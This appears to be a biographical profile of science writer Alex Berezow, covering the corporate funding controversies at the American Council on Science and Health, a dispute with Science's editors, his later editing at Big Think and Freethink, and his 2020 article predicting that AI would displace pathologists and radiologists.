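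The documents also describe a plan for ACSH staff to raise money by approaching companies about particular disputes, including California's Proposition 37 on GM labels. Gilbert Ross, then executive director, did not dispute that the documents were genuine. He told the magazine that the sources of support were "irrelevant to our scientific investigations" and that only science-based facts counted, even when donors disliked the result. ACSH also said that it took no corporate or trade-association money earmarked for specific research. That claim is hard to reconcile with an entry for $37,500 from the American Petroleum Institute marked "fracking", made when ACSH was preparing a review of fracking's health effects. The label alone does not prove that the money paid for the review.

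Emails that emerged in lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup describe ACSH's dealings in 2015 with Roundup's maker, Monsanto. U.S. Right to Know reports that Monsanto agreed that year to fund ACSH and asked it to help defend glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, after the WHO's cancer agency raised concerns about it. Ross wrote to a Monsanto executive that ACSH worked hard every day "to prove our worth to companies such as Monsanto". A Monsanto scientist told colleagues that ACSH had "PLENTY of warts" but that they would not get better value for their money.

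ACSH can fairly answer that companies give to groups that already agree with them. It had campaigned against smoking for decades, which suggests that it didn't simply write whatever its donors wanted. But in the emails, a leader of ACSH presents its work to a donor as a service, and a reader deciding how far to trust an article on glyphosate would want to know that.

In *Thom Golab Named 3rd President* (2019), ACSH described itself as neither a trade association nor a representative of any industry. On its website, it says that it raises its money "primarily from individuals and foundations", which does not exclude corporate gifts. Berezow's replies were angrier and gave less detail. In a 2019 article, he accused critics of lying about ACSH's positions and funding but named no donors. Most of the article consists of abuse he had received, some of it antisemitic or threatening. That December,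 in *Top 10 Junk Science and Bogus Health Claims ACSH Debunked in 2019*, he wrote that U.S. Right to Know had been getting "marching orders" from a lawyer who was suing Monsanto and whom prosecutors had charged with attempted extortion. Even if that was true, it would not make the emails less genuine.

### What the money says about Berezow's own articles

The leaked accounts and the Monsanto emails all predate Berezow's arrival, so they are evidence about the organization he joined, not his writing. He had defended GM crops, vaccines and nuclear power at RealClearScience and in *Science Left Behind* years before ACSH paid him. In his farewell he wrote that Golab trusted the editorial team and let it work "unimpeded". His word is the only evidence for this, but the documents don't contradict it.

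Berezow sat on *USA Today*'s board of contributors, and the newspaper ran columns by both him and Campbell. In February 2017, 30 health, environmental, labor and public interest groups asked its editors to stop giving ACSH a platform, partly because the paper was not telling readers about ACSH's corporate funding. The editorial page editor, Bill Sternberg, refused, and according to U.S. Right to Know, the paper never disclosed the funding.

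The groups had a point about disclosure. Berezow published *Journalists Regurgitate 'The Monsanto Papers'* on the ACSH site two weeks before he left. Without a list of donors, readers could not tell whether the company he was writing about still helped to pay for the site, though that does not show that the article was wrong.

His mistakes about the coronavirus in early 2020 suggest a different source of bias, since no donor obviously stood to gain from his comparison with flu. ACSH exists to debunk health scares, and most of those it writes about are exaggerated. Someone who does that work for years may come to expect the next alarm to be false too.

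### The essay that *Science* dropped

The funding dispute affected Berezow directly in February 2020, when a senior editor at *Science*, Tim Appenzeller, stopped the publication of an essay about Berezow's career. Berezow had pitched it in December to the journal, which runs a weekly column about scientists' working lives, and an associate editor, Katie Langin, had accepted it. They had taken it through nine revisions over two months, about 20 hours of work by his estimate. *Editors at Journal 'Science' Call Me a Corporate Shill* quotes the email he received, which called ACSH controversial "because it has accepted money from corporations". On 12 February, Berezow posted the ninth revision on the ACSH site. In it he refers to his employer only as "a science and consumer advocacy nonprofit".

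Berezow sent the editors five questions and gave them 24 hours to answer. He asked why *Science* published columns by industry scientists and took corporate advertising if company money was a problem, and whether the real reason was political. He also objected that Langin had added "liberal egghead" to a list of insults he had received, which implied that his critics were on the right when most were on the left.

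Berezow printed Appenzeller's reply in *Editor at Journal 'Science' Doubles Down on Double Standard*. Appenzeller apologized for the wasted revisions. He wrote that the column was about personal careers and that arguments over ACSH and its funders would have overshadowed Berezow's story. He said *Science* took no position on whether those funders influenced ACSH, and had no reason to think that Berezow was untrustworthy or that industry-funded science was "automatically suspect". He also said that "liberal egghead" was an editing mistake that Berezow had been given the chance to correct.

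On that evidence, nobody at *Science* called Berezow a corporate shill, and Appenzeller made a point of saying he wasn't one. But Appenzeller's explanation is not fully convincing. ACSH's reputation was already known in December, so the editors could have rejected the essay before asking for nine revisions. And if they worried that readers would be suspicious of the funders, adding a line to disclose ACSH's corporate support would have been more open than dropping the piece.

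Berezow did not suggest such a line. He answered that the allegations about ACSH were "complete lies and distortions" and that he had always been transparent about who he was and what he did. He had been open about his job title, but the editors were worried about ACSH's donors. He also mocked Appenzeller's English degree and suggested that he make coffee for a living.

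## Editing Big Think and Freethink, and writing about artificial intelligence

After leaving ACSH in March 2021, Berezow joined Big Think as a senior editor. He became its executive editor and then executive editor of Freethink. His Big Think author page lists no dates for these jobs and no later employer.

The subjects of his essays give a rough idea of when he was there. He wrote about Omicron, a COVID-19 variant that the WHO named in November 2021, and about a Netflix series, released in March 2023, on the missing airliner MH370. By April 2024 he was publishing on the ACSH site again, but he may still have been at Big Think, since he had written for Geopolitical Futures while working at ACSH. A later Big Think staff page lists Robert Chapman-Smith as editor-in-chief and no executive editor.

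Freethink Media, which owns Big Think, is more hopeful in tone than ACSH and tells readers that daily news "should inspire people to build a better world". Berezow still wrote critical pieces there. He accused Netflix of exploiting the loss of MH370 to push conspiracy theories, and he blamed the biomedical and public health establishment partly for its own loss of credibility.

### The signed essays

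Berezow's essays for Big Think ranged well beyond science. He praised Armenia for making chess compulsory in schools and wanted the United States to do the same, because he thought chess teaches children to think and to cope with failure. In an essay on the war in Ukraine, he wrote about his grandmother, who was born there in the city of Druzhkivka. He thought it was too early to tell whether Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter was good or bad.

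Two of the essays explain equations. One is ∆G = ∆H − T∆S, where ∆H is the change in heat content, T is the temperature and ∆S is the change in disorder. Chemists use it to work out whether a reaction can run without a supply of energy, which it can if ∆G is negative. The other is the equation for photosynthesis, in which plants turn carbon dioxide and water into glucose and oxygen. ∆G is positive for this reaction, so plants need sunlight.

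He also wrote an essay on five features of scientifically rigorous studies, which starts from the point that not everything presented as scientific is. He was less strict in another essay, where he called Isaac Newton the smartest person in the world and made the untestable claim that Newton's brilliance "never has been, nor ever will be, surpassed".

Berezow is more careful in the Omicron essay. He correctly argued that no rule forces a variant to become less deadly, though he still saw reason for hope. He was responding to many people's hope that the virus would become milder, which rested on the belief that viruses always do. Natural selection favors viruses that spread well, and people with COVID-19 usually infect others early in the illness. A death weeks later does little to reduce the virus's spread, so selection does not reliably make it milder.

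His defense of gain-of-function research is weaker. In these experiments, scientists give an organism new abilities, such as infecting a new species, often to learn which natural changes to watch for. Berezow pointed out that nature had produced smallpox, Ebola, HIV, influenza and plague "all on her own", and joked that Mother Nature had apparently not banned such research. This history is a good reason to study dangerous microbes, and it shows that a ban would not end pandemics. But it doesn't settle the actual dispute, which is whether the added risk of an accident or theft outweighs what scientists learn from the experiments. Berezow had also left that risk out of his article on keeping the smallpox virus.

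Berezow also wrote that football is risky but that bicycling to work is "far more dangerous". As with his comparison of coronavirus and flu, whether he is right depends on what one counts. Traffic kills cyclists, while football players rarely die on the field but take repeated blows to the head. Football could therefore be safer as measured by deaths, even if it is not as measured by brain injuries. Any comparison should also account for how many people do each activity and for how long.

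### Technology and forecasting

In his last months at ACSH, Berezow published three articles that relate to how he judged technology and prediction, though none is explicitly about AI. The first, *MLS Soccer Shows Why Nate Silver's FiveThirtyEight Predictions Are Worthless*, is dated 25 November 2020. FiveThirtyEight was a website known for giving the odds of elections and sports matches.

It is hard to prove that forecasts of this kind are "worthless." If a forecaster gives a team a 70 percent chance, the team should fail to win about three times in ten, so a few upsets prove nothing. One common test is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, while someone who says 70 percent about events that happen 70 percent of the time scores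 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). To call the soccer forecasts worthless, one would have to show that they did no better than a simple guess over many matches. By the same standard, Berezow's early forecast about the coronavirus, which was badly wrong, is a poor measure of his judgment on its own.

On 29 December 2020, four days after Anthony Warner set off a bomb in Nashville, Berezow published *Anti-Tech Terrorism: Was Nashville Bomber Anthony Warner Afraid of 5G?* 5G is a generation of mobile phone networks that some people believe harms health. The title presents the motive as a question but already labels the attack anti-technology terrorism. Berezow also wrote about a danger that technology itself creates in *Hacking DNA Sequences: Biosecurity Meets Cybersecurity*, published on 14 January 2021.

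### The 2020 article on AI and medical jobs

Berezow's one known signed article on AI, *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Pathologists, Radiologists, Microbiologists?*, came a few months before these. Daily Quiddity's blog post *A.I. Invades Medical Specialties* (2020) links to the original at a web address dated 21 August 2020. Berezow wrote, "Artificial intelligence is getting really, really good." He argued that it could now do skilled work that people had thought "robot-proof", and that the biomedical professions were "ripe for overhaul".

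His main evidence was a new paper in *The Lancet Digital Health* on an algorithm that detects prostate cancer. The algorithm flagged 98 percent of the patients who had cancer (its sensitivity) and cleared 97 percent of those who did not (its specificity). Berezow called this "phenomenal accuracy".

The usefulness of such accuracy depends on how common the cancer is among the people tested. If 400 of 1,000 patients had it, the algorithm would find 392 of them and wrongly flag 18 healthy patients, so about 96 percent of its positive results would be correct. If only 10 in 1,000 had it, the algorithm would find nearly all 10 but wrongly flag about 30 others, so only a quarter of its positive results would be correct. Pathologists mostly examine prostate tissue from men whom doctors already suspect of having cancer, which is closer to the first case, so Berezow's enthusiasm was reasonable. He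 also reported, from a press release, that the algorithm had found six cancers that pathologists missed, but he did not say how many cases they had examined, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

Berezow did not think that AI would make pathologists obsolete. He noted that demand for them was rising, because new cancer cases were increasing faster than the number of people entering the field. But he expected AI to reduce the number needed, since computers could diagnose the easy cases and leave the hard ones to pathologists.

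The growth in work will determine whether that means fewer pathologists than today or only fewer than hospitals would otherwise need. If easy cases take up 40 percent of pathologists' time and AI handles all of them, 60 percent of the work remains. The number of cases would then have to rise by two-thirds before hospitals needed as many pathologists as before. A smaller rise would be enough if someone had to check the AI's diagnoses.

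Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of AI, later gave a reason to expect strong growth. He told Fortune (2025) that making doctors five times as efficient could give everyone five times as much health care for the same price. He saw "almost no limit" to how much care people would take if it were free. That may be true of care in general, but less so of prostate biopsies, which few patients want for their own sake. Hinton was gloomier about routine work and thought receptionists and customer service staff were already vulnerable.

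Berezow claimed that radiologists were "in trouble", citing a January 2020 article in *Nature* in which an algorithm detected breast cancer better than they did, with fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. Reducing both is impressive because a radiologist who flags more scans usually misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms. Still, reading breast scans is only one part of radiology, and Berezow moved quickly from this result to a claim about radiologists in general.

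The section on microbiologists drew on his training. He had once considered becoming a clinical microbiologist, whose job is to identify the causes of patients' infections. The traditional method is to grow the bacterium and run metabolic tests on it, which is slow and laborious. Viruses are much harder to identify. Berezow asked why anyone would do all this when machines could read a microbe's DNA. He gave the example of the company Karius, which could return results within 24 hours of receiving a sample.

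This is a good example of automation but a poor one of AI, because the main advance he described is DNA sequencing. Sequencing also doesn't replace everything the traditional laboratory does. Many viruses, including influenza and the coronavirus, carry their genes as RNA, so a laboratory has to copy these into DNA before such a machine can read them. Growing a bacterium also lets microbiologists test directly which antibiotics kill it.

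Berezow ended by arguing that "even coders won't be safe forever", because software could already write code and so a robot could program itself or other robots. He named no such software, but his prediction about the technology has held up well, as AI models now write a large share of new code.

In the same passage he called fears of a "Robot Apocalypse" far-fetched, but gave no reason. The remark fits poorly with his claim about self-programming machines, since people who fear losing control of AI often start from the possibility that it will improve itself. No other signed statement by Berezow on AI safety or human extinction is known, and none on how governments should regulate AI.

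### How the medical claim has held up

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) provides the strongest recent support for Berezow's view of what AI can do in medicine. In a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, Microsoft had its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians work through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 percent for the system and 47 percent for the physicians.

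Microsoft's system went further than anything Berezow described, because it had to select questions and tests, while the algorithms in his article looked for one disease in one kind of image. But the comparison did not cover the three professions he wrote about, and it measured diagnoses rather than jobs. A hospital could use such a system to employ fewer doctors or to have the same doctors see more patients.

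"Sceptic of AI hype" is therefore a poor description of Berezow in the 2020 article. At ACSH, he usually took an alarming claim from a prominent outlet and told readers not to worry. Here he raised the alarm himself, concluding from a few promising results that "few if any jobs are truly robot-proof". He was sceptical only about an AI apocalypse, and his optimism about the technology proved better founded than some of his examples.

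### AI articles by other people

Readers could easily credit Berezow with other writers' opinions, because ACSH's *artificial intelligence* topic page shows ten article summaries without bylines. One matches the opening of his jobs article. Another describes an idea as "dumb enough to sound like it came from Elon Musk". ACSH's *Alexa* topic page shows that line with the article *Artificial Imbecility: Alexa in Your Bathroom*, also without naming the author. The line's only connection to Berezow is that he worked for ACSH.

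His later articles for ACSH add little. According to ACSH, he published *How the regulator-activist-legal complex threatens American technological innovation* on 10 June 2024. The title suggests he opposes some regulation, but the title doesn't mention AI, and in 2012 he supported government checks on GM crops.

Big Think also published Eric Siegel's *A.I. is a big fat lie*. An executive editor helps decide what a publication runs, but may choose an article because readers might find it interesting, without agreeing with it. When Berezow was at RealClearScience, for example, the site published his 2013 article attacking patents on cDNA alongside one that disagreed with him.
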